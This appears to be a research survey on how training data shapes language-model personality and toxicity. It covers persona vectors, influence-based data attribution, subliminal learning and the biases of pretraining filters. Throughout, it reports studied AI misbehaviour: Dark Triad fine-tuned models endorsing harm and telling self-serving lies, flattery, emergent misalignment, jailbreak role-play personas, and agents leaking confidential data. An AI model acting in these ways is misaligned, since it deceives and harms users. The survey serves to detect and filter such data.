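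The headline figure depends a good deal on the choice of forums. Of the 1,200 training posts, 900 came from disorder forums, so a classifier that guessed in proportion to its training data would have assigned 75% of the texts to a disorder. The classifier did more than guess, since it assigned 74% of the texts from misinformation forums to the ordinary category, and guessing would not have favoured two disorders so heavily. But 124 of the 218 hate texts came from a single forum, r/TheRedPill, while the ordinary forums covered subjects such as Apple products, farming and college applications. Embeddings reflect what people write about as well as how they write, and a forum about men's grievances towards women probably shares more subjects with a forum on troubled relationships than with one on farming.

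Similar language also does not establish a diagnosis. Nobody had confirmed that members of the disorder forums had the disorders, and each text combined posts by many people, whereas a diagnosis applies to one person. The match depended on the available labels. When Alexander and Wang removed the narcissistic and schizoid forums from the training data, many of the same hate texts instead matched borderline personality disorder, antisocial personality disorder and complex post-traumatic stress disorder.

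Alexander and Wang warn that their results do not show that people with psychiatric disorders are prone to hate speech or are a substantial source of it. In an interview for Dolan's *Online hate speech mirrors language in Cluster B personality disorder forums* (2025), Alexander said that the reason for the similarity is still unknown. A developer who treated this similarity as a sign of toxicity would probably delete posts in which people describe their illness and ask for help.

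### Models told to play a personality

Evidence about prompted models is clearer. In *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, Wang, Li and colleagues wrote prompts that describe a person with a high or low score on each HEXACO trait. With these prompts, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B continued 1,199 especially provocative openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows the Perspective toxicity scores of the continuations, averaged across the three models, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without a personality prompt, the average was 20.2.

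| Trait | Prompt describes a high scorer | Prompt describes a low scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 8.7 | 33.8 |
| Extraversion | 11.6 | 14.2 |
| Honesty-humility | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| Openness to experience | 12.5 | 19.0 |
| Emotionality | 12.5 | 20.7 |
| Conscientiousness | 14.6 | 18.1 |

Agreeableness matters far more than any other trait. The same was true on BOLD, a set of mostly harmless openings, where the low-agreeableness prompt raised the average from 3.1 to 10.0. This is not very surprising, because HEXACO describes disagreeable people as critical, stubborn and quick to anger, so a prompt based on that description comes close to asking for hostile text.

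Ten of the twelve prompts made the models less toxic than no prompt at all, including both the high and low prompts for four of the six traits. Perhaps any description of a person makes a model less likely to write as if it were continuing a web page. The study has no neutral description to test this, so the fairest comparison is between the high and low prompts for the same trait. The difference between them is 25 points for agreeableness but less than 2 for honesty-humility.

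Honesty-humility had only a small effect on toxicity, but it changed the text a great deal. Models told to be dishonest and conceited began to flatter, and the share of continuations with a clearly positive tone rose from 25% to 67%. One opening stopped just before the speaker said what they thought of anyone who criticises them. GPT-4o mini called such a person an "absolute genius" when playing a character low in honesty-humility, and an "absolute fool" when playing one low in agreeableness. Perspective gave the two continuations toxicity scores of 2.4 and 61.2.

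Flattery lowered toxicity only where the openings were provocative. On BOLD, the low honesty-humility prompt slightly raised average toxicity, from 3.1 to 3.4. It also made two of the three models more likely to choose stereotyped answers in a multiple-choice test of social bias. Wang, Li and colleagues advise against using this prompt to reduce toxicity, since users could lose trust in an insincere model. The result also shows that developers can't treat bad character and a high toxicity score as stand-ins for each other.

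### Training text and measured personality

Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, changed the training data instead of the prompt. They continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on 11 different selections from the Pile, such as court documents, classic literature, or programming forums combined with code. They trained each version on about 69 million tokens, then gave it a 1,000-item Big Five questionnaire.

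They also measured five features in a sample of each corpus:

- the share of sentences that give a command or instruction
- the variety of the vocabulary
- the average length of sentences
- how much the emotional tone varies
- how impersonal the text is, judged by its pronouns

Wang, Zhuang and Liu conclude that such features cause changes in personality, for example that commands make a model more extraverted. Their figures don't support this. The selection of mathematics and scientific papers had by far the most commands, at 12.1% of sentences, but the model trained on it scored 2.99 for extraversion, compared with 3.33 for the original Llama. Across the 11 models, the correlation between commands and extraversion is about −0.32, which is negative rather than positive and could easily be due to chance.

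Their account of conscientiousness has a similar problem. They propose that long sentences make a model conscientious only when the vocabulary is repetitive. But the most conscientious model, trained on Wikipedia and medical papers, had the second most varied vocabulary of the 11. More seriously, the researchers observed these features without varying them. Court documents differ from programming forums in subject, format and age as well as in sentence length. To isolate one feature, someone would have to rewrite a corpus so that only that feature changed. The study tested the models on academic exams and did not measure toxicity.

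Fine-tuning can change questionnaire scores much more. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues trained seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on statements from Dark Triad questionnaires. They trained the models to strongly agree or strongly disagree with each statement, whichever gave the darker score. They then tested the models with the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5 that shares no items with the training data.

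| Trait in the training data | Machiavellianism score | Narcissism score | Psychopathy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

In other tests, the models trained on all three traits endorsed harmful actions in 44% of dilemmas where the harm had no good justification, up from 22%. They also told an average of 1.44 self-serving lies in three opportunities, up from 1.03. Training on the opposite answers lowered the Dark Triad scores.

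Lulla and colleagues did not measure toxicity, which would have been hard because their models had adapted so closely to short, fixed answers that they were of limited use for anything else. Their training data also consists of open declarations of character, whereas a developer screening a corpus would look for much subtler signs in ordinary prose.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to keep harmful training data from giving a model a broadly misaligned persona. They trained a base model with 120 billion parameters on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode marked by an invented token. They then fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with the token in the prompt.

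When the prompt left out the token, about 17% of the finished model's answers on general tests were misaligned, compared with 41% for a model with the same fine-tuning that had not seen the documents. The separation was imperfect, since the rate rose to 37% when a prompt merely mentioned "quarantine mode" in ordinary words. These tests measure misalignment rather than toxicity, as do the alignment ratings Costa and Vicente used to study models trained on insecure code.

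*Alignment Pretraining* also reports Dark Triad scores for models pretrained on different depictions of AI. Most of the differences in personality disappeared after post-training. Psychopathy scores remained somewhat higher for models whose corpus still contained ordinary discussion of AI, with or without extra stories of misbehaviour, but the researchers call this inconclusive.

None of these training experiments measured both personality and toxic output. The closest test of writing style, fine-tuning on helpful answers full of swear words, did not include a personality questionnaire.

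### Whether the questionnaires work on models

Psychologists trust a questionnaire when people answer it consistently, its scales separate the traits they are meant to, and its scores predict behaviour. Language models' answers don't reliably meet any of these conditions.

The Llama models may not have given meaningful answers. A program that picked each answer at random from 1 to 5 would average 3, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The original Llama 3 8B averaged between 3.07 and 3.33 on the five traits, with standard deviations of 1.32 to 1.44. Its further-trained versions also averaged close to 3. With roughly 200 items per trait, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.2 between two models. Agreeableness, which mattered most in the prompting experiment, ranged only from 2.86 to 3.14 across the 11 versions.

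Chat models answer more consistently, but their scores may not separate one trait from another. Every group of models that Lulla and colleagues trained on dark answers scored highest for Machiavellianism, whichever trait the training data described. Training on Machiavellian statements raised psychopathy scores by 1.70 points, while training on psychopathic statements raised them by only 1.42. This may be partly because OpenAI's rules forced the researchers to drop 20 of the psychopathy items for its models. People's scores on these traits also overlap. Still, the simplest explanation is that the models learned to play a generally bad character and answered every scale accordingly.

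The link to behaviour is uncertain as well. The models with dark scores did endorse more harm and tell more lies, though those tests also consisted of short, fixed answers. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) found that steering can make a model describe itself as more callous without making it act more callously. The researchers steered a model with internal features found by two methods, contrastive and semantic. Both kinds of feature raised the model's score on the Short Dark Triad. At full strength, the contrastive features also raised its score on a test of antisocial decisions in new situations, from 1.38 to 2.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the semantic features had no measurable effect on its decisions.

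A person's personality scores stay fairly stable from one conversation to the next, but a single sentence in the prompt can change a model's. A model's scores therefore mean little unless the reader knows the prompt. In *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, telling models that they were helpful, honest and harmless assistants lowered their scores on all three Dark Triad traits.

The models' pretraining data probably also included text about the questionnaires. When Wang, Li and colleagues gave their prompted models a HEXACO test, the scores moved in the intended direction, and they took this as proof that the prompts had worked. But the prompts described high and low scorers, so the test may show only that the models could match a description to the corresponding answers.

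### What a profile could add to a toxicity score

Developers can already score training text for toxicity at little cost. A personality profile would be worth having only if it predicted something about the resulting model that the toxicity score did not. Suppose that researchers trained many models on different texts. Let r₁ be the correlation between the toxicity score of the training text and the toxicity of the model's output, r₂ the correlation between the profile of the text and the toxicity of the output, and r₁₂ the correlation between the score and the profile. Together, the two predictors explain this share of the variation in output toxicity:

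R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 r₁ r₂ r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

With invented values of 0.6 for r₁ and 0.3 for r₂, the toxicity score alone would explain 0.36 of the variation. If the score and the profile had a correlation of 0.5, adding the profile would leave R² at exactly 0.36. The profile would have some predictive value on its own but add nothing to the toxicity score. If the two were uncorrelated, R² would rise to 0.45.

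The Reddit study suggests that questionnaire traits are nearly unrelated to toxicity scores, so they could add information that the scores miss. But developers can't get questionnaire answers for a web corpus, and traits inferred from text would probably overlap more with toxicity, because word-count tools and toxicity classifiers both respond to angry and negative words. The value of r₂ is unknown because none of these studies compared the personality profile of training text with the toxicity of the resulting model.

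There is better evidence that training text can contain warning signs that a toxicity score misses. Domingues and colleagues found that training models on mostly civil but harmful answers, such as bad advice and insecure code, made them write more toxic text. But a reviewer could recognise the harm in such answers without a theory of personality. Persona vectors, which measure character through a model's activations, might also detect it without a questionnaire.

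A direct test would need two sets of documents matched for subject, length and toxicity score, one written with contempt for the reader and the other with goodwill. Researchers would train otherwise identical models on each set several times and have people rate the output. If the contemptuous set made models more toxic, developers would have a reason to screen for the writer's character as well as for rude words. Otherwise, they would learn little about a model's future toxicity from personality profiles, despite the effort of producing them.

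## Traits inside the model and their use in screening fine-tuning data

Personality questionnaires work poorly on language models, but researchers can look for a trait in a model's activations. A developer who finds the trait there can try to strengthen or weaken it, and can check whether training examples would push the model towards it.

### A trait as a direction

At each layer, a model's activations form a list of a thousand or more numbers. If a is this list and v is a direction of length 1, the dot product v · a measures how far the activations point along v. If v corresponds to hostility, the product should be high when the model processes hostile text and low for friendly text. Steering replaces a with a + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α weakens the trait.

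A direction that separates hostile text from friendly text may only track something that often accompanies hostility, such as swearing. Steering, which adds the direction to the model's activations, is a better test. If this makes a polite model hostile, the direction has some causal role, although the model may also produce hostility in other ways.

### What preference training leaves in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for toxicity inside GPT-2 medium, a small model that was already old. They trained a probe that separated toxic from harmless comments in a Jigsaw dataset with 94% accuracy, then searched the model for components whose output aligns with the probe's direction.

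Each of the model's 24 layers contains 4,096 small units called neurons. Neuron i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. When the activations x arrive, it adds this to them:

σ(x · kᵢ) × vᵢ

The function σ is close to zero unless x points along the key, so the key determines when the neuron fires. The value determines what the neuron contributes. Some value vectors make a recognisable group of words more likely. One promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and several others promote obscenities. Subtracting one of these vectors from the activations in the last layer lowered the average Perspective score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

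Lee and colleagues then applied direct preference optimisation, using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. The average toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the toxic neurons hardly changed. Instead, many tiny adjustments elsewhere moved the activations away from the toxic keys, so those neurons fired less. When the researchers multiplied the keys of just seven toxic neurons by ten, the score rose back to 0.458.

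*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later found this account incomplete. The researchers set only the toxic neurons in several models to the activity they would have after preference training. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the drop came from elsewhere in the model.

The reactivation result still stands, but it doesn't show that the seven neurons had contributed much to the model's toxicity before, since amplifying them tenfold could make a model toxic even if they hadn't. The safer conclusion is that a model can become much more polite while the components that promote abusive words stay nearly unchanged. That would help explain why later fine-tuning can bring toxic output back so easily.

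### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

Neurons that promote insults are fairly easy to recognise by the words they promote, but a character trait can show in text without any particular words. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* looks for such traits in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a dictionary of 2.1 million. Each item, called a feature, has its own direction.

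The researchers measured how active each feature was on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

They named the most effective one the "toxic persona" feature. In web text, it is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, such as quotes from villains. In chats, it is active on prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by having it play a character. Steering GPT-4o towards this feature produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice and scathing reviews.

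This is good evidence for Marks and colleagues' proposal that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already knows from pretraining. It is weaker evidence about rudeness because, although the feature responds to toxic speech, the researchers scored the model's answers for malicious intent and illegal or unethical advice, not for insults.

The toxic persona feature may also work as an early warning. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. The feature was already more active when 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. But the researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for, and they compared models before and after a short round of fine-tuning. A developer looking for an unknown problem after months of post-training would find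 this harder.

### Villains on the web

Vetter and colleagues repeated this kind of search on four open models they had fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice. In all four, the fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to get around restrictions. It weakened features for refusals, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant.

Of 126 promising features used to steer the well-behaved models, about a fifth caused misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the answers coherent. The table shows the strongest feature in each model.

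| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers with steering | Highest rate after fine-tuning on harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The 62% is probably a little too high, since the researchers chose the best feature and strength using the same questions they used to calculate it. But chance can't explain much of it, because steering three of the models with randomly chosen features produced misaligned answers less than 1% of the time on average. Steering could also repair misaligned models. After Llama was trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for claims about being an assistant lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

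To find out what kind of text these features respond to, Vetter and colleagues ran one million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by each feature's average activation. The highest-ranked documents included descriptions of villains from fan sites, stories of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion posts on all sorts of subjects. The developers of the four models have not published their training data, so it is not publicly known whether the models had trained on these particular pages. The ranking also doesn't show that such pages created the features, because a feature for villains will respond to descriptions of villains whatever text it was learned from.

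Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the highest-ranked pages for 23 features, and the targeted feature became more active in 21 cases. For three of the features, they also had a model write a suitable question for each page, so that the page became the answer. Fine-tuning on these pairs made the models incoherent more than misaligned. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, from Gemma 3, with 32% of its answers incoherent. Fine-tuning on villain stories might be expected to produce a misaligned model if such stories were the cause.

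GPT-4o mini then wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages. After fine-tuning on 1,000 of these pairs, Gemma 3 had a misalignment rate of 10.4%, and fewer than 10% of its answers were incoherent. Pairs that GPT-4o mini based on random web pages led to a rate of only 4.0%, so the villainous content contributed to the misalignment.

The failed pairs also had a question followed by an answer, so this format alone is not enough. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the role of the assistant. A villainous answer to a user's question shows the model a villain in that role, which a story about a villain does not.

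This result is a problem for screening data by feature activity alone, because a page can strongly activate a suspicious feature and still do little harm in training. A filter that removed every such page would delete a lot of fiction for an uncertain benefit. A proper test would compare models pretrained with and without these pages, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford to do.

### How persona vectors score a training example

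Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a simpler way to find a trait, which takes four steps and does not need a dictionary of millions of features.

1. The developer names a trait, such as "evil", and describes it in ordinary language.
2. Software writes prompts that should bring out the trait and prompts that should bring out its opposite.
3. The model answers both kinds of prompt, and the software averages its activations over each group of answers.
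4. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the persona vector.

In an invented model with only two activations, the evil answers might average (1.9, 2.1) and the others (1.3, 1.3). The persona vector would then be the difference, (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. Anthropic's researchers checked their vectors by steering a model with them. Adding the "evil" vector made the model talk about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user.

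To screen training data, the developer compares each reply in the dataset with the reply the model would have given anyway. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for this score, called the projection difference:

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply in the training data, y′ is the model's own reply to the same prompt, and a( ) stands for the model's activations on the text in parentheses. Suppose a user asks how to fix a tap and the dataset's reply is sneering, with activations of (1.5, 1.0). Its projection on the persona vector (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.7. The model's own reply has activations of (0.2, 0.1) and a projection of 0.2, so the projection difference is 1.7 − 0.2 = 1.5.

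| Invented training example | Training reply | Model's own reply | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A villain's speech that the user asked for | 3.4 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| A sneering answer about a tap | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| A courteous answer about a tap | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The villain's speech is the most evil example, but training on it should change the model little because the model would have written something similar. The sneering answer is milder, but training on it should change the model more because it differs much more from what the model would have written. Inoculation prompting is based on the same reasoning.

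To compute the full score, the model must write its own reply to every prompt, which takes time. Kowal and colleagues tested a shortcut that skips this reply and uses only v · a(x, y). It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 142 seconds for the full score. As the table suggests, the shortcut can waste effort on text that resembles what the model already writes.

### What the vectors caught in real chats

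Anthropic's researchers first applied the method to datasets they had built to induce undesirable traits, such as one with wrong answers to mathematics problems. Training on it made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to invent facts. They report that the training data's effect on the persona vectors predicted well which traits each dataset would induce.

A harder test used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers fine-tuned models separately on conversations with a high projection difference, conversations with a low one, and a random selection. The high-scoring conversations increased the trait more than the random ones did, and the low-scoring ones usually had the opposite effect.

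The pattern held even after a language model had removed the conversations that openly showed the trait, so the persona vectors detected something this filter had missed. Some requests for romantic or sexual role-play activated the sycophancy vector, and replies to vague questions encouraged the model to invent facts. In those replies, the chatbot may have guessed what the user meant instead of asking. A reviewer reading one such reply would probably find nothing wrong with it.

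The tests on training data covered evil, sycophancy and invented facts, and none of them measured toxic output. Anthropic also experimented with politeness, which is closer to toxicity, but not in those tests. The method could also be used to find a vector for contempt or abuse, as long as the developer can describe the trait and get the model to show it.

Getting a model to show a trait can be difficult because some models refuse to produce the bad examples. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports this problem in 6 of 106 combinations of trait and model, mostly for traits close to harmful behaviour. Finding the best layer and steering strength also took about 13 hours of GPU time per trait. That is a small amount of computation for one trait, but it adds up for a long list of traits, and the search must be repeated whenever the model changes.

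A developer who needs a flagged dataset can steer the model towards the bad trait during fine-tuning and stop steering afterwards. When Anthropic's researchers tried this, it left less for training to change, as inoculation prompting does. The models kept most of their good behaviour and lost little or no general ability, whereas steering a finished model away from the trait made it less capable.

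### Tracing harm to particular examples

Persona vectors measure whether an example resembles a trait. Data attribution tries to estimate how much each example contributed to a behaviour. The surest way would be to retrain the model without the example, but nobody can afford to do that thousands of times. Influence functions approximate the answer:

influence of example z = −∇φ · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

φ is a measure of the behaviour, and L(z) is the model's loss on the example. The symbol ∇ stands for how much a quantity changes as each parameter changes, and H describes how sharply the overall loss curves. In a model with a single parameter, suppose that raising the parameter by one unit would raise bad behaviour by 2 and lower the loss on z by 3, and that H is 10. The influence is then −2 × (−3) / 10 = 0.6. The positive number means that giving the example more weight in training would make the behaviour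 worse.

An influence score usually estimates a training example's effect on one particular output, and the highest-scoring examples often just share words with that output. Kowal and colleagues therefore replaced the output with a direction such as a persona vector. They fine-tuned two small models on datasets that were half harmless and half bad, then retrained them without the examples each method ranked highest. Their method reduced evil behaviour most. The projection difference often did about as well as ordinary influence functions, in about an eighth of the computing time.

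They also derive the projection difference from the influence formula. The derivation ignores the curvature, assumes that parameter changes affect the activations in the same simple way for every text, and replaces the gradient with the difference between two replies. These are big simplifications, so the derivation helps explain the score's success but doesn't guarantee that it will work on another dataset.

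In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) at EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, asked whether all bad examples are equally bad. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 training runs for each choice of examples to remove. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, an open classifier that scores how harmful a reply is.

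| The fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random examples | About 45%, as with all the data |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Influence scores contain information that WildGuard's scores do not. But the benefit for a developer is small, because a model that misbehaves 40% of the time is still unusable. Even models trained only on low-influence examples became misaligned.

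A plain harmfulness score does better on a more realistic problem, in which half the training set is good advice. WildGuard separated the good advice from the bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence scores (0.5 is chance). Filtering with WildGuard changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering by influence. A toxicity classifier would probably pass most of the bad advice because it is civil, but a classifier built to detect harm evidently catches it. Most developers should probably try a harm classifier before anything more elaborate.

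An example's influence also depends on the model. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. One developer's published list of dangerous examples may therefore be of limited use to another. Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples have more influence. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to have more, but selecting data by those qualities worked less well than selecting it by influence score.

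### Preference data that rewards insults

The most realistic test of attribution involves a behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into the model. After supervised fine-tuning, the open model OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests. After preference training, it complied with some of them if they included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri searched the 378,000 preference pairs in the training data for the cause.

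They took 150 prompts on which the two versions of the model differed, subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, and averaged the differences to get a probe. For each preference pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected reply from those for the accepted one and measured how closely the result pointed in the probe's direction. The method is similar to the projection difference, but it uses the rejected reply in place of the model's own.

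Many of the highest-ranked pairs looked mislabelled. One of the top five rewarded the model for writing a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, as the user had asked, and penalised a polite refusal. Other pairs in the same dataset did the opposite, including one that rewarded the model for declining to insult someone.

Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeating the preference training reduced harmful replies by 63% without lowering scores on tests of mathematics and instruction-following. Swapping the accepted and rejected replies in those pairs instead reduced harmful replies by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics scores. Xiao and Aranguri achieved the largest reduction, 84%, by a cruder method. They dropped everything written by the four worst of the twenty language models that had produced the dataset's replies.

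The researchers compared the probe with a gradient-based method and with GPT-5 mini, which scored how much more toxic the accepted reply was than the rejected one. Both did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a few pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000. Running the probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for GPT-5 mini. The $30 excludes building the probe, which requires a model that already misbehaves. Paulo and colleagues' influence scores have the same drawback, because they start from a misaligned model's answers.

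### Forecasting the damage before training

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, designed a system to work without a misbehaving model. Given a model, a dataset and a type of failure such as deception or sycophancy, it estimates the probability that fine-tuning on the dataset will make the failure noticeably more common. They tested it on combinations of 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure, and measured each failure with multiple-choice questions.

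Current language models are bad at predicting which failures a dataset will cause when they are simply asked. Their AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, so some did no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues built a system that splits up the task. One model inspects the dataset and reports anything that might corrupt the model being trained. Another rates how consistently the data pushes towards each failure, and the highest rating is used to estimate how broad the damage might be. A simple statistical formula combines the ratings with how often the failure usually appears after fine-tuning and how prone the model already is to it. The AUC rose to 0.80 on stronger models and datasets that the system had not seen before. That is accurate enough to help decide which datasets to examine more closely, but not reliable enough to approve one.

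Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to filter 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, an ordinary chat dataset that had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter. They gave the forecasts to a classifier, which selected the conversations to drop. On the multiple-choice questions, this approach added the least misalignment for all four models they tested, with one tie.

They then audited GPT-4.1 in open-ended conversations, which are closer to real use. Fine-tuning on all the data raised its misalignment score by 0.13. The increase was 0.12 when the data was first filtered by a classifier without the forecast, and 0.09 when the classifier had the forecast. The improvement from 0.13 to 0.09 could easily be noise. The error bar for 0.09 overlaps the result for no filtering, and removing a random half of the data changed the increase by twice as much, from 0.13 to 0.21.

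### Traits that survive the removal of every bad example

All these methods assume that a bad example can be detected by a reader, by a classifier or from the model's own activations. But some data seems to carry a trait without any visible sign of it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the best-known case. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes picks up the obsession, although the data never mentions cats. Experimenters have found this effect, called subliminal learning, in versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen and Gemma. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is right, developers who instead fine-tune all of a model's parameters may face less risk from it.

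The effect is easy to overestimate. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on data from a teacher with no preference also changes the probability that a model names a particular animal. The change was often largest for animals that the model already named frequently. An experiment therefore needs a control model trained on this neutral data, and only the difference from that control counts as transfer.

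Phantom transfer is a related effect that can occur even when the teacher and student are different kinds of model. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) cites an experiment in which a teacher's attitude passed to models from other families, even after the researchers had paraphrased the whole dataset. Dixit looked for the same effect in data for AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records of such tasks, some with harmful steps such as slowing down another user's program. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on several versions of this data and counted how often the model leaked confidential information in an unrelated test.

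| Fine-tuning data | Tests in which the model leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Public dataset of tool use | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Records with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| The same records with every harmful step removed | 24.6% |

Deleting the harmful steps made almost no difference. The records that Gemini wrote as harmless from the start did less damage, so some trace of the harmful intent seems to have remained in the other steps. Dixit could not determine whether that trace lies in the names of the tools or in the order in which the agent used them.

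The hidden remnant accounts for only about nine points of the increase in the rate between the first and last rows. Gemini's harmless records account for the other 10.9 points, more than half of the total. Dixit used only one student model and a single test prompt for leaking, and another prompt might give a different gap.

Nobody has shown that toxic language spreads in this way. ToxiGen scores worsened by similar amounts after training on all the datasets, including the public one, so there is no sign that the hidden remnant made the model more hateful. But assuming that toxic language is an exception would be risky. A developer might delete the insults from thousands of replies written by a hostile model and find that a student model trained on the rest becomes hostile anyway.

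Activation-based methods offer a partial defence at best. In *The Balloon Effect* (2026), researchers identified the components that a teacher model uses to write a hidden trait into its output and altered them while it generated the data. In the one setting where they went on to train a model on the data, this cut the transfer of the trait by 46% to 52% compared with altering random components. They had to know the trait and control the teacher, and a developer who downloads a dataset can usually do neither. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that no validated method can find an unknown hidden trait in a real model's training data before training. After training, checking which words the model has become more likely to use can reveal some of these traits, such as a favourite animal, but not a change in behaviour that isn't tied to a particular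 word.

A developer can still find out where the data came from. Claude and Gemini followed the same instructions for the same harmless tasks, yet their records had different effects. In Goodfire's experiment, removing all the data from four source models worked better than removing individual examples. Anyone who generates training data with a language model should therefore record which model wrote each example and what instructions it was given, because the examples may not reveal either.

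## How well pretraining filters work and whose text they remove

A developer can read a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples or have a large language model read it. Either method would cost too much for a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens, so developers rely on rough signs of toxicity, such as a page's address, the words on it or the score of a small classifier. All of these filters miss some toxic text and remove some harmless text. The harmless text they remove is disproportionately by or about particular groups of people.

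### How each type of filter decides

A blocklist of web addresses is the filter that needs the least computation, because the software only has to look up where a page came from. One widely used blocklist is UT1, a collection of lists that schools use to control internet access. People and automated programs add to it, and its maintainer updates it two or three times a week. Its adult section had about 3.7 million entries when *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) described it. The list covers single pages as well as whole sites, so it can block part of a social network. Arnett and colleagues point out that such lists reduce pornography but do not directly address other toxic text. For example, an abusive comment under a news article gets through if the site isn't on the list.

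Filtering with a word list requires scanning the text, which still takes very little computation. C4's developers discarded any page containing even one word from a list originally meant to keep embarrassing words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published versions of C4 with and without this filter. It removed 8% of documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of tokens (42 billion of 198 billion). The removed documents averaged 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the rest.

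This bias against long pages follows from the rule. If a listed word turned up by chance once in every 10,000 words, the filter would remove about 4% of 400-word pages and 33% of 4,000-word pages, even if none of them were toxic.

The text a word list catches also depends on who wrote the list. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran two lists on Common Crawl sentences that mention named people. The most frequent matches for C4's list were "dick" (also a man's name), "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude", so it mostly filters sexual text. A list derived from HateBase, a database of hateful terms, most often matched terms such as "slave", "blacks", "of white" and "married to", so it could flag harmless text like a wedding announcement.

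Small classifiers learn from labelled examples. The simplest add up a weight for each word or short phrase, which makes them fast but less sensitive to context than neural classifiers such as Perspective. A less common method, which Albalak and colleagues describe, is to train a small language model only on adult and harmful text and remove the pages that the model predicts well.

Classifiers disagree a great deal about which sentences to flag. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the classifier used for Dolma flagged 2,649 sentences, an open tool called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and Perspective flagged only 459 at a threshold of 0.8. Profanity-check flagged 36% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. Two developers who report using a toxicity classifier may therefore have removed largely different text.

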